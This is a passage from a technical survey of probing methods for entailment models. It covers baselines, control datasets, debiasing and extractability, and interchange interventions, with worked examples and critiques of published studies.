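L = KL(β ‖ α) − average log₂ p(labels)

The first term is the length of the code that describes the weights. It grows as β, the distribution of the weights after training, moves further from α, the distribution that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The second term averages over weights drawn from β.

In ELMo's word layer, which ignores context, Voita and Titov's probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so selectivity was negative. The second version of the code gave a more sensible result, 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones. Description length also distinguished the trained ELMo from a copy with random weights above the word layer. On grammatical relations between words, the probe on the first layer scored 94.0% with trained weights and 90.3% with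 random ones, and the code lengths were 80,000 and 103,000 bits.

Voita and Titov say that the two versions of the code agree, and they mostly do. But when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the weight-based code was slightly longer for the trained second layer than for the random one (56,800 bits against 54,300), while the block-based code was shorter for the trained layer. Small differences in code length are therefore no more reliable than small differences in accuracy.

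Ease of separation can also be measured without training a classifier. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) calculate the smallest number of random dimensions, N*, in which a linear boundary can still separate two classes of vectors. They call 2/N* the capacity. They measured it in a language model that worked through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. Capacity for the value of a sub-expression peaked just before the model wrote that value, fell, and rose again when the next step up required it. A linear probe's accuracy stayed high long after the first peak. A probe can thus recover a value at points where the model is apparently not using it, though capacity, like accuracy, measures separability rather than use.

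### Baselines with simpler inputs

Other baselines keep the real labels and give the probe something simpler to read.

| Baseline | What the probe reads | What it means if the baseline scores as well |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | Vectors from the same network with random weights | The score does not depend on entailment training |
| Bag of words | Counts of the words in each sentence | The score does not depend on word order or on context |
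| Hypothesis only | The hypothesis, without the premise | The score does not depend on how the sentences relate |

The untrained encoder should keep the trained model's word vectors, since these alone can carry much of the information. The hypothesis-only baseline is best known from work on entailment labels, such as Poliak and colleagues' tests of InferSent, but it is just as useful for reasoning types. TaxiNLI assigns a type only when the premise-hypothesis pair requires that reasoning, so a probe that does as well without the premise as with it has probably learned the typical features of such hypotheses.

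A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. A bag-of-words classifier has one weight per word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and many of those words will appear only once in TaxiNLI's 10,071 pairs. It may score lower than a probe on dense vectors simply because it has too little training data. Averaged word vectors are a fairer baseline for a dataset of this size.

Similar accuracy for a trained model and an untrained baseline can also mislead. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained BiLSTM over ELMo's word vectors and obtained 96.3% probe accuracy on part-of-speech tags, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. On accuracy alone, that layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training. But its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on the second layer relies less on recognising individual words and must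 get its accuracy from something the layer has learned.

### How a negation probe can read the entailment label

Negation is associated with contradiction in MultiNLI. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never". If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be. An entailment model's later vectors have to contain information about the label, so a negation probe can use that information instead of a representation of negation.

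In a hypothetical test set of 600 pairs, half require negation, and the model's vectors perfectly encode the entailment label and nothing else. The probe can then do no better than answer "negation" for every contradiction and "no negation" for every other pair.

| Entailment label | Pairs requiring negation | Other pairs | Probe's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 240 | 60 | negation | 240 of 300 |
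| Entailment | 30 | 120 | no negation | 120 of 150 |
| Neutral | 30 | 120 | no negation | 120 of 150 |

The probe is right on 480 of the 600 pairs, or 80%, against a majority rate of 50%. The usual checks do not catch the problem. With randomly assigned labels the probe would score about 50%, so its selectivity is 30 points. Its description length is short because the rule is simple enough to learn from a few examples. An untrained encoder does not contain the entailment label, so comparing against one could even suggest that training had taught the model about negation. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the vectors genuinely encode the target property, but in this example the vectors encode a different property.

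The remedy is to probe within one entailment label. Among the contradictions, the probe is right 80% of the time, which is no better than always answering "negation". It also has no advantage within the other two labels, where the majority answer is "no negation". A researcher can also balance the types within each label, here by keeping 60 contradictions, 30 entailments and 30 neutral pairs of each type. The probe is then right on 120 of 240 pairs, which is chance. Balancing the training data as well as the test data is safest, because the label then doesn't help the probe predict the type during training.

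Balancing on the correct label may not be enough, since the vectors reflect the model's own decision, including its mistakes and its confidence. Ravuru and Srivastava edited MultiNLI pairs to remove surface features such as negation words while preserving the relation between the sentences, and measured how predictions changed. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten features they tested and RoBERTa's on six. The features associated with contradiction did not affect RoBERTa. BERT may therefore predict "contradiction" more confidently when a contradictory pair contains "never", and a probe could detect that confidence. Grouping pairs by the label the model predicts, and matching them on its confidence, would reduce this leak.

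A probe may use the entailment label even when it doesn't need to. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for probes trained to maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training examples. In an invented example, the first number in each vector records negation and the second records contradiction. Two pairs with negation lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two without it at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first number classifies all four correctly. But a boundary that uses only this number is 1 unit from the nearest pairs, while one that weights both numbers equally is 1.41 units from all four. Training to maximise the margin therefore produces equal weights. Under mild conditions, logistic regression tends towards the same boundary on separable data if it trains for long enough.

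The vectors in this case do record negation, so the probe's success is real, but its weights are still misleading. A new pair at (1, −1), which has negation but is not a contradiction, would fall exactly on the boundary. The problem is more serious when a researcher takes the weights as the direction in which the model stores negation.

### When the benchmark determines the reasoning type

In Sahoo and colleagues' study of Qwen3-14B, the dataset format matches the reasoning type on every question. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0 and present a passage and four options. They counted science questions from ARC-Challenge, which also have four options, as inductive. The abductive questions came from αNLI, and each gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses explains them better.

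The probe used the model's vector at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any of its answer. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. Every prompt ended with the same words, so the early layers had little information at that position to distinguish the questions. Later layers bring in information from the rest of the prompt, including its subject and vocabulary as well as whatever reasoning it calls for, so the rise in accuracy may not mean that the model is starting to represent reasoning types.

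Since a probe for the source benchmark did just as well, Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the influence of format. They fitted a regression that predicts each vector h from the question's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction ĥ and trained new probes on what remained:

r = h − ĥ

Accuracy fell to about 33.5% for both reasoning type and source, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format accounts for the entire separation and that no structure specific to reasoning remains.

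That conclusion does not follow, because the test would have given this result for almost any model. The regression uses each question's source to predict the average vector for its benchmark, and subtracting that prediction leaves all three benchmarks with the same average. The best fit for logistic regression then has all its weights at zero, and the probe can only guess. Suppose one coordinate detected deduction perfectly, with a value of 1 for every LogiQA question and 0 for all others. Its averages on the three benchmarks would be 1, 0 and 0, so subtracting them would leave 0 for every question. The regression would have removed a real representation of deduction along with the format, because the benchmarks and reasoning types match one to one.

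Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that including the source may remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only the number of options and the response length. That test would be better but still imperfect, because every abductive question has two options and every other question has four. Removing the effect of the option count therefore also removes the average difference between abduction and the other types.

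The reported accuracy of 33.3% for option count alone cannot be right as described. A classifier given only the option count can identify all 250 abductive questions. If it labels every four-option question deductive, it gets another 250 right, for 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. The paper cites 33.3% as evidence that option count partly separates the types, but that is the score for guessing. With only the four-option questions, a probe still distinguished LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so something besides option count must differ between them. It could be vocabulary, subject matter or the type of reasoning.

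Sahoo and colleagues ran two further experiments meant to show that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. In one, they compared each written solution with short descriptions of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, using the model's own vectors to measure similarity. The closest description matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which they treat as barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. But with several hundred solutions, a gap of nine points is about five times the standard error, so there is some relation between the benchmark and the style of the solution. It is hard to say whether this relation amounts to different reasoning, because hand-written descriptions are a crude measure, as Sahoo and colleagues note.

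The other experiment used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's vectors while it runs. It took questions the model had answered wrongly and moved the model's vectors from the average for one reasoning type towards the average for another. The model then answered 40.0% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. The p-value was 0.286, which corresponds to five of the random directions doing at least as well ((5 + 1) / (20 + 1)). But the experiment used at most 15 questions, so the difference amounts to about one question. Even if the chosen direction had beaten all 20 random ones, the p-value would have been 1/21, or 0.048. A test this small could easily miss a real effect, so it is weak evidence that the direction has no special role.

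The criticism of the design still applies to any model probed with a separate benchmark for each reasoning type. Sahoo and colleagues recommend always reporting how well a probe predicts the source. They also propose benchmarks in which all reasoning types share the same format and vocabulary, and probing for subtypes within a single benchmark such as LogiQA. Their other stated limitations are that they tested one model, with its thinking mode switched off, and that ARC questions may mix several kinds of reasoning.

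The within-dataset design suits entailment models. TaxiNLI already follows it, since all its pairs come from MultiNLI, but its ten genres could still differ in how often each reasoning type occurs. A researcher could check this by predicting the type from the genre alone, and could test probes on genres left out of their training data.

### Separating properties that occur together

Holding one property constant uses up data quickly, and some of TaxiNLI's types are too rare to divide by label and genre. Conditional probing keeps all the pairs. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on a baseline B together with the model's vector h, and another on B with zeros in place of h:

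gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance on held-out data. The more usual comparison, Perf(h) − Perf(B), penalises the model for losing information that the baseline has. In ELMo, the usual comparison with word vectors gives the first layer an advantage of 0.20 bits on coarse parts of speech and the second layer 0.16. The conditional gains are 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers therefore concerned what a word reveals without its context.

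For a negation probe, B could contain the entailment label, the word counts and the model's output probabilities. In the invented example of 600 pairs, the label alone gives 80% and adding the vectors still gives 80%, so the gain is correctly zero. A linear conditional probe must use the same weights on h for every label, so it could miss negation if the model encoded it in one direction for contradictions and another for entailments. Separate probes for each label avoid this limitation.

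Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a regression that reconstructs the model's vectors from a set of known properties. They measure the share of variation that it fails to explain:

unexplained variance = squared error of the reconstruction / total squared variation = 1 − R²

They then leave out one group of properties and refit the regression. If the unexplained variance rises, the omitted group held information that the others lacked. In BERT, leaving out grammatical properties raised the unexplained variance even when the regression still included fixed word vectors, so the grammatical information was not just a by-product of word identity. Leaving out the word vectors raised it more.

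The two directions can give quite different impressions, because a property can be easy to decode and still account for very little of what the vectors contain. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with up to 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with up to 70.3%, but leaving out the speaker's identity affected the reconstruction less than leaving out the sounds.

For an entailment model, the properties would be the words, the entailment label and the reasoning types, and the researcher would measure the effect of leaving out one type. Shen and colleagues warn that such results depend on which properties the researcher includes, and that a group described by many numbers has an advantage over one described by few. A yes-or-no mark for negation would therefore seem less important than a 300-number word vector. Their method is also observational, so a model's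 decision could depend heavily on a property that explains little of the variance.

Neither method can separate properties that always coincide. On Sahoo and colleagues' questions, a conditional probe given the source would gain nothing from the vectors, and an encoding probe would predict the vectors equally well without either the source or the reasoning type, because each carries the same information as the other. Separating them requires different data, either test pairs in which the two properties vary independently or training data in which one of them stays constant.

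## Training experiments in which the probed property is useless

Ravichander and colleagues changed the entailment model's training data, whereas the baselines in the previous section change the probe's inputs or labels. They trained models on sentence pairs in which a property such as tense never varied, so it could not help predict the label, and then tested whether a probe could still decode it. The probe decoded the property about as well as it did from models trained on ordinary data. This is the best-known evidence of incidental encoding, in which a model's vectors contain a decodable property that the model does not need for its task.

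### Control datasets

Ravichander and colleagues call their altered training sets control datasets. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are different: they randomise the probe's labels and do not change the model's training. Ravichander and colleagues used a parser on MultiNLI and, for each property, kept only the pairs in which both sentences had the same chosen value. One set has 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs are all in the past tense. Another has 102,452 pairs with singular subjects, and a third has 43,178 pairs with singular direct objects. They chose the values that left the most pairs to train on.

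The parser's labels matched those in Conneau and colleagues' probing data for 88% to 89% of sentences, so the past-tense set probably still contains some present-tense sentences.

Training on fewer pairs could change what a model encodes, so for each control dataset, Ravichander and colleagues trained comparison models on the same number of pairs drawn from all of MultiNLI, where the property varies. They used four sentence encoders. CBOW ("continuous bag of words") adds up the word vectors in a sentence. The other three are BiLSTMs: one keeps the last states, one averages all the states, and one takes their maximum. All four started from GloVe word vectors and adjusted them during training.

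They then froze each encoder and trained a nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer of 200 units, to predict the property from the vector of a single sentence. The nonlinearity probably matters little for tense and number, since Conneau and colleagues' linear probes came within about three points of a similar network on both. The verbs and nouns that carry the property in the probe's test sentences never carry it in its training sentences, so the probe could not succeed by memorising, for example, that "walked" is past tense.

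The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for the BiLSTM that averages its states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | GloVe vectors, property varies | GloVe vectors, property constant | Random vectors, property varies | Random vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

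The first two columns isolate the effect of the property's usefulness during entailment training. The probe decodes tense with 82.93% accuracy when tense could have helped and 82.79% when it could not. Across all four encoders and three properties, probe accuracy is on average 0.8 points higher for the models trained on varied data, and at most 2.6 points higher. It is higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, so usefulness may contribute a little, but it cannot explain why all these probes beat guessing by more than 20 points.

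The models trained on control data also did well at entailment. The control-trained averaged BiLSTM scored 65.1% on past-tense development pairs, compared with 63.5% for its comparison model, and the control-trained model did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Evidently, a model can learn to label pairs in which a property is constant without training on data in which it varies.

The training sets must be the same size for the comparison to be valid. When the BiLSTM that keeps its last states is trained on 102,452 varied pairs, the probe decodes subject number with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 71.8% when it is trained on the full MultiNLI. Accuracy is lower with the full data for all three BiLSTMs and all three properties. If Ravichander and colleagues had compared their control-trained model (78.9%) with the one trained on the full data, it would have seemed that making subject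 number useless improved its encoding by seven points.

### The contribution of word vectors

Much of the information about tense comes from the pretrained word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaged BiLSTM on the full MultiNLI twice, once starting from GloVe vectors and once from random ones. The probe's accuracy on tense was 82.48% with GloVe and 61.40% with random vectors. For CBOW, the corresponding accuracies were 83.74% and 60.14%. GloVe mattered less for number. The probe's accuracy on the subject's number fell from 76.53% to 67.68% for the BiLSTM.

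A probe on an entailment model therefore partly measures what the GloVe vectors encode, and those vectors were not trained on entailment. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the word vectors, because the model that started from random vectors was also worse at entailment (63.3% against 70.1%) and may have encoded less about its sentences for that reason. However, this difference in entailment accuracy can't easily explain a gap of 21 points.

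Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the control experiment with random word vectors instead of GloVe, so the model had to learn everything from the entailment data. The last two columns of the table show the results. The property's usefulness for the task again added almost nothing, an average of 0.3 points across the four encoders.

All of these scores are still above 50%, and it is unclear why. Entailment training may have taught the models something about tense even when tense was constant. But each word has its own random vector, so a probe can also learn that "had" or "was" elsewhere in a sentence usually goes with a past-tense main verb. The study doesn't include an untrained encoder with random word vectors, which would show how much of the score this explains.

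### A task with a known solution

With natural sentences, it is hard to be sure which properties a model needs, so Ravichander and colleagues invented a task whose solution they knew. The premise and hypothesis are strings of up to 30 letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter, "a" or "b". For example, "b" entails "bc" but not "acb". The probe has to detect whether a string contains "c", which never comes first and so never affects the correct answer.

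They inserted "c" in four different ways, each with 20,000 training pairs. The accuracies below come from probing a 200-unit BiLSTM that keeps its last states. The BiLSTM solved the entailment task perfectly in every version, and guessing would give the probe 50.2% accuracy.

| Version | Strings that contain "c" | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Half of all strings, chosen at random | 90.3% |
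| Uncorrelated | Premises that begin with "a" | 93.6% |
| Partial | Premises and hypotheses that begin with "a" | 91.1% |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the premise entails the hypothesis | 100.0% |

In the noise version, the probe detects "c" nine times out of ten, although "c" reveals nothing about the label. The probe's score differs by less than a point in the partial version, where a model could solve the whole task using "c" instead of the first letter, by checking whether both strings contain it or neither does. Ravichander and colleagues call "c" a partial explanation of the label in this version, but by their description a string without "c" always begins with "b".

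Ravichander and colleagues trained BiLSTM encoders with between 10 and 600 units. All of them did about equally well on the task, but "c" was harder to decode from the smaller ones, apparently because they have less room for information the task doesn't require. Varying the probe from 10 to 1,000 units, with one or two hidden layers, had no consistent effect, and every probe detected "c" well above chance.

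They conclude that models "learn to encode" such properties, which goes further than the evidence. An LSTM's state changes when it reads a "c" even before training, and the task only requires it to preserve the first letter. Without results from an untrained encoder, it is equally possible that training did not remove information that was already there.

They also tried to force the information out. During training, an additional classifier, the adversary, learned to predict "c" from the sentence vectors, while the encoder learned to defeat it:

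encoder's loss = entailment loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ sets the strength of the pressure. If a model loses the property and keeps its accuracy, it did not need the property. In the uncorrelated version with λ = 0.5, a new classifier's accuracy on "c" fell from 93.6% to 62.3%, and entailment accuracy stayed at 100%. But with λ = 1.5, the new classifier was back at 99.1%. In the noise version, no value of λ worked. The adversary did no better than chance, yet a new classifier detected "c" with at least 94.5% accuracy, more than without any adversary. Failing to remove a property is therefore not evidence that the model needs it.

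### How far the result reaches

The result is still a standard reference for the difference between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside a similar finding about human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

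The evidence is less direct for reasoning types. Tense and number are properties of one sentence, and word vectors contain much of the information about them. A reasoning type depends on both sentences, so no word vector contains it. The experiments show that models can encode a property that is useless for their task, but they could encode much less information about a property that they have to compute by comparing two sentences.

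The study also lacks a property that the models are known to use. It does not show that the comparison models relied on tense when tense varied. If they ignored it, similar probe scores would be unsurprising, and the experiment cannot show how much a score would rise for a natural property that a model uses.

Another limitation is that training does not push the model to discard a property that is held constant. Suppose one number in the sentence vector is 1 for past tense and −1 for present. In the past-tense dataset it is nearly always 1, so it adds the same amount to the classifier's scores for nearly every pair. The classifier can cancel that amount with its constant term, so the number causes no errors for training to correct. In contrast, if a property varies but is unrelated to the label, any influence it has on the scores will cause errors.

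In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers to recognise an object's shape, texture or colour while the other two properties varied independently of the answer. They then trained linear probes for all three. Training made the irrelevant properties harder to decode than in the untrained network, but probes could still decode them above chance. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) found a similar effect in BERT, which tended to encode the 68 linguistic properties tested less precisely after it was trained to identify a writer's native language.

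Hermann and Lampinen also found that incidental encoding depends on how hard a property is to compute. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list determined an easy property, which a linear classifier could read from the input, and the other half determined an exclusive-or property, which required a hidden layer. A probe could decode the easy property even when it was unrelated to the label, but could reliably decode the exclusive-or property only when separate tests showed that the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

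This suggests that success with some probes is stronger evidence that a model needs the probed property than success with others. The presence of "not" in a sentence is an easy property, so an entailment model may well encode it even if the task doesn't require it. Whether exactly one of two sentences is negated is an exclusive-or property, which a model trained from scratch is less likely to encode unless the task requires it. The argument is weaker for BERT, which may have learned to compute such relations during pretraining on general text. The argument also doesn't apply to vectors that already contain products of the two sentences' coordinates, such as the combined vector in the BiLSTM models.

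Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probe result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If information is missing from a vector, no later layer that depends only on that vector can use it, whereas a positive result doesn't show whether the model uses the information. But a probe's failure is good evidence that later layers can't use the information only if the probe is at least as capable as those layers, and a linear probe often isn't. Their own probe had a hidden layer, as did the classifier that predicted entailment from the same vectors. This makes the probe's failures more informative, although the classifier could also compare the two sentences. They acknowledge that a model may encode information that a particular probe cannot recover.

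### Debiased models make the bias easier to decode

Negation words and word overlap are closer to reasoning types than tense is. Both help predict the label in MultiNLI, since negation words suggest contradiction and overlap suggests entailment. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested what happens inside BERT when training discourages it from relying on such patterns.

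The debiasing methods they studied first train a weak model that captures the pattern, then use its predictions to adjust the main model's training. Debiased focal loss, for instance, multiplies the loss on each pair by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model assigns to the correct label. With γ = 2, a pair with p = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and a pair with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.64, so the main model learns mostly from pairs on which the pattern gives the wrong answer. Product of experts combines the two models' predictions during training, so the main model can reduce the loss only slightly by relying on the same pattern. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to match a teacher model's predictions, but with less confidence on pairs with high p.

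Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes on BERT's vector for each pair. One probe detected whether the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. They measured its accuracy and its compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. Higher compression means the property is easier to extract. The table gives the results for models trained on MultiNLI, with one example of each debiasing method. The last column gives the models' accuracy on non-entailment HANS pairs whose words overlap.

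| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Before entailment training | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary entailment training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

All eight debiased models did better on HANS than the ordinary model, and word overlap was easier to decode from them. Increasing γ in debiased focal loss made word overlap even easier to decode. The trends were the same when the probing data was split by entailment label, so the probe was apparently not just detecting the label.

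The pattern is less regular than the paper's title suggests. Mendelson and Belinkov report a positive correlation between robustness and extractability in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, negation words in MultiNLI, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. Some MultiNLI models did no better on difficult test pairs even though negation words had become easier to decode. On SNLI, two debiased models improved on HANS while word overlap became harder to decode.

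The overlap information in debiased models is not necessarily incidental, since a model might need to detect overlap in order to treat those pairs more carefully. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation of this kind, in which the debiasing methods change how strongly a model associates the pattern with a label but leave the pattern in its vectors. The probe measures how clearly the model encodes overlap, but it cannot show whether overlap pushes the decision towards or away from entailment.

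A model can also become more robust without the pattern becoming easier to decode. Lyu and colleagues trained BERT to give similar vectors to pairs that share a label but differ in their surface patterns, and different vectors to pairs with similar patterns but different labels. This lowered compression for word overlap to 2.8, compared with 3.3 for their ordinary BERT and 3.7 to 4.3 for three earlier debiasing methods. They report that their model also outperformed those methods on test sets designed to defeat the patterns. A linear probe could still detect overlap with 85% accuracy.

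Probing results are more encouraging when BERT is compared before and after ordinary entailment training. Compression rose from 1.9 to 3.2 for word overlap, which helps predict the label, but fell from 3.05 to 2.38 for tense and from 2.11 to 1.83 for subject number. The change during training therefore seems to provide information about usefulness that a single score does not, though three properties are too few to establish a rule.

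Mendelson and Belinkov's counts also show that a control dataset for negation words is feasible. About 63,000 of MultiNLI's training pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis, nearly as many as Ravichander and colleagues had for past tense, and about 330,000 do not. A researcher could train a model on either group and compare it with one trained on the same number of mixed pairs. Unlike tense, negation words are known to help with the ordinary task, so the experiment would show how much a property's usefulness adds to a probe's score. However, it would control only for the presence of a negation word, not for whether a pair requires reasoning about negation.

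### Ease of extraction as a predictor

The best defence of probing is that decodability may help predict which properties a model will use, even if it does not prove use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) examines why a model would rely on word overlap when better information is available. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, yet after entailment training BERT classifies "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer".

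Their hypothesis is that two things matter, how easily the model can extract each property before it learns the task, and how much evidence the training data contain against the misleading one. They consider a target property t that always gives the correct label and a spurious property s that usually accompanies it. The evidence against s is the share of training examples that have s without t. They measure ease of extraction by description length and compare the two properties:

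relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

where MDL is the description length of a property's labels. A high ratio means that the target is the easier one to extract.

They first trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious property was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether the sequence contained a 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the model learned to ignore the 2 with counterexamples in only 0.1% of its training data. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the model kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the spurious rule.

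They then tested BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and an LSTM with GloVe vectors on judging whether sentences are grammatical, using 20 combinations of target and spurious property. In one combination, the target property is whether the grammar permits a word like "ever", and the spurious property is the presence of a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both properties. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" contains a negation word but is ungrammatical. For each combination, they found the smallest share of such counterexamples in the training data that made the model almost perfect. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious property, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the LSTM and −0.50 for GPT-2.

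Related experiments had similar results. When two properties of an image predicted the label equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. Their small networks even favoured an easy property that matched the label 80% of the time over an exclusive-or property that matched it 90% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar relationship in GPT-2 models rewarded for writing text with the right sentiment, although it excludes runs in which training failed.

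These results support a narrower use of probes than most probing studies make. Lovering and colleagues found that comparing the extractability of two competing properties explained a model's behaviour better, in most cases, than the extractability of either property alone. A probe score for negation would therefore need to be compared with scores for other properties that could predict the label, such as word overlap. Lovering and colleagues also measured extractability before training on the task. Mendelson and Belinkov probed their models after training and found that word overlap could become easier to decode while the models relied less on the rule that overlap means entailment. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that even among properties a network has fully learned, some dominate its vectors for reasons such as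 their simplicity or how early the network learned them.

Lovering and colleagues' measure is also not a probe in the strict sense, because they calculated description length by training the entire model to detect each property, without freezing it. In the language experiments, they measured how extractable the target property was by training the model to separate sentences with both properties from sentences with only the spurious one, which is close to the task whose difficulty they were trying to predict. These choices make a strong correlation less surprising, and a linear probe on frozen vectors might predict less well. They add that they have not shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a property, and suggest testing this by changing how extractable a property is before training on the main task, for example by first training the model to parse sentences.

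## Swapping internal vectors to test whether a decoded relation is used

How easily a property can be extracted can at best predict whether a model will use it, while an intervention tests use directly. Geiger and colleagues applied all the usual methods to a single problem by measuring the models' answers, training linear probes, and moving vectors from one sentence pair to another. The property they studied was *lexrel*, the broader-or-narrower relation between the two words that differ in a sentence pair.

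### Answers before and after training on "not"

The plants-and-flowers example comes from Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a dataset of 2,678 pairs. Geiger and colleagues built the pairs by taking sentences from SNLI's training data and replacing one noun in each with a broader or narrower word from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They used only replacement words that also occur in SNLI's training data and discarded sentences that sounded unnatural. Each replacement gives two pairs, one in each direction, with opposite labels. The algorithm that labels them finds *lexrel* and reverses it if "not" is present.

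The table gives the percentage accuracy of four models trained on SNLI, before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Guessing would score 50% on MoNLI.

| Model | SNLI, before | MoNLI without "not", before | MoNLI with "not", before | SNLI, after | MoNLI with "not", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
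| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 94.4% on the pairs without "not" and 2.2% on those with it. A model that applied the word relations but ignored "not" would show this pattern, because it would get the negated pairs backwards. The training data had few examples that could correct this, since only 38 SNLI pairs have a negation in both sentences. But adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, changed the results very little.

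Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on pairs with "not" and tested them on 200 other such pairs, whose replaced words never occur in the fine-tuning pairs. All four models scored at least 90%, though only BERT did so without losing accuracy on SNLI. A BERT with no pretraining on general text reached 62.3%, so some of the answers can be predicted from surface patterns in the data.

Geiger and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the models compute *lexrel* and then reverse it, since success on such a test has no formal link to any particular internal structure. CBOW's 95.5% supports their caution, because CBOW only adds up each sentence's word vectors before classifying. Every fine-tuning and test pair also contains "not", so a model could pass by always reversing the relation, without checking for "not".

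### Probes at 36 locations

Geiger and colleagues probed the fine-tuned BERT at three input positions: the premise's replaced word, the hypothesis's replaced word, and the marker that BERT adds at the start. Across 12 layers, this gives 36 locations. At each one they trained a linear probe, with a bottleneck of four units, to predict *lexrel*, and another to predict the entailment label.

The probes decoded *lexrel* with high accuracy and high selectivity at 34 of the 36 locations, all except the start marker's first two layers. They could decode the label everywhere except in the start marker's first four layers. At layers 3 and 4 of the start marker, then, a probe could decode *lexrel* well but not the label, as one would expect if BERT computed the relation first and then used it to compute the label.

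The results at the two word positions are less informative. A very specific word such as "sitars" can only be the narrower word of its pair, so a probe that recognises "sitars" in the hypothesis can predict *lexrel* without information about the premise. High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't rule out this shortcut.

### How a swap works

Geiger and colleagues call their test an interchange intervention. It uses two sentence pairs, a base i and a source j, and one location L in the network. The researcher first runs the model on j and saves the vector at L. The researcher then runs the model on i, replaces the vector at L with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers compute a label.

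The same operation makes sense for the algorithm. Running it on i with the value of *lexrel* from j gives

- the original label of i, if *lexrel* is the same in both pairs
- the opposite label, if it differs

If BERT stores *lexrel* at L and uses it, the swap in BERT should always produce the label that the algorithm gives.

The base is the premise "The three children are not holding plants" with the hypothesis "The three children are not holding flowers". The premise's word is broader, "not" reverses the relation, and the label is entailment. The source is another MoNLI pair, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" with the hypothesis "A man is talking to someone in a car". Here the premise's word is narrower, and the label is also entailment. The researcher replaces the base's layer 3 vector for "flowers" with the source's layer 3 vector for "car". The algorithm's stored relation is now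 "narrower", and the base still contains "not", so the algorithm predicts neutral.

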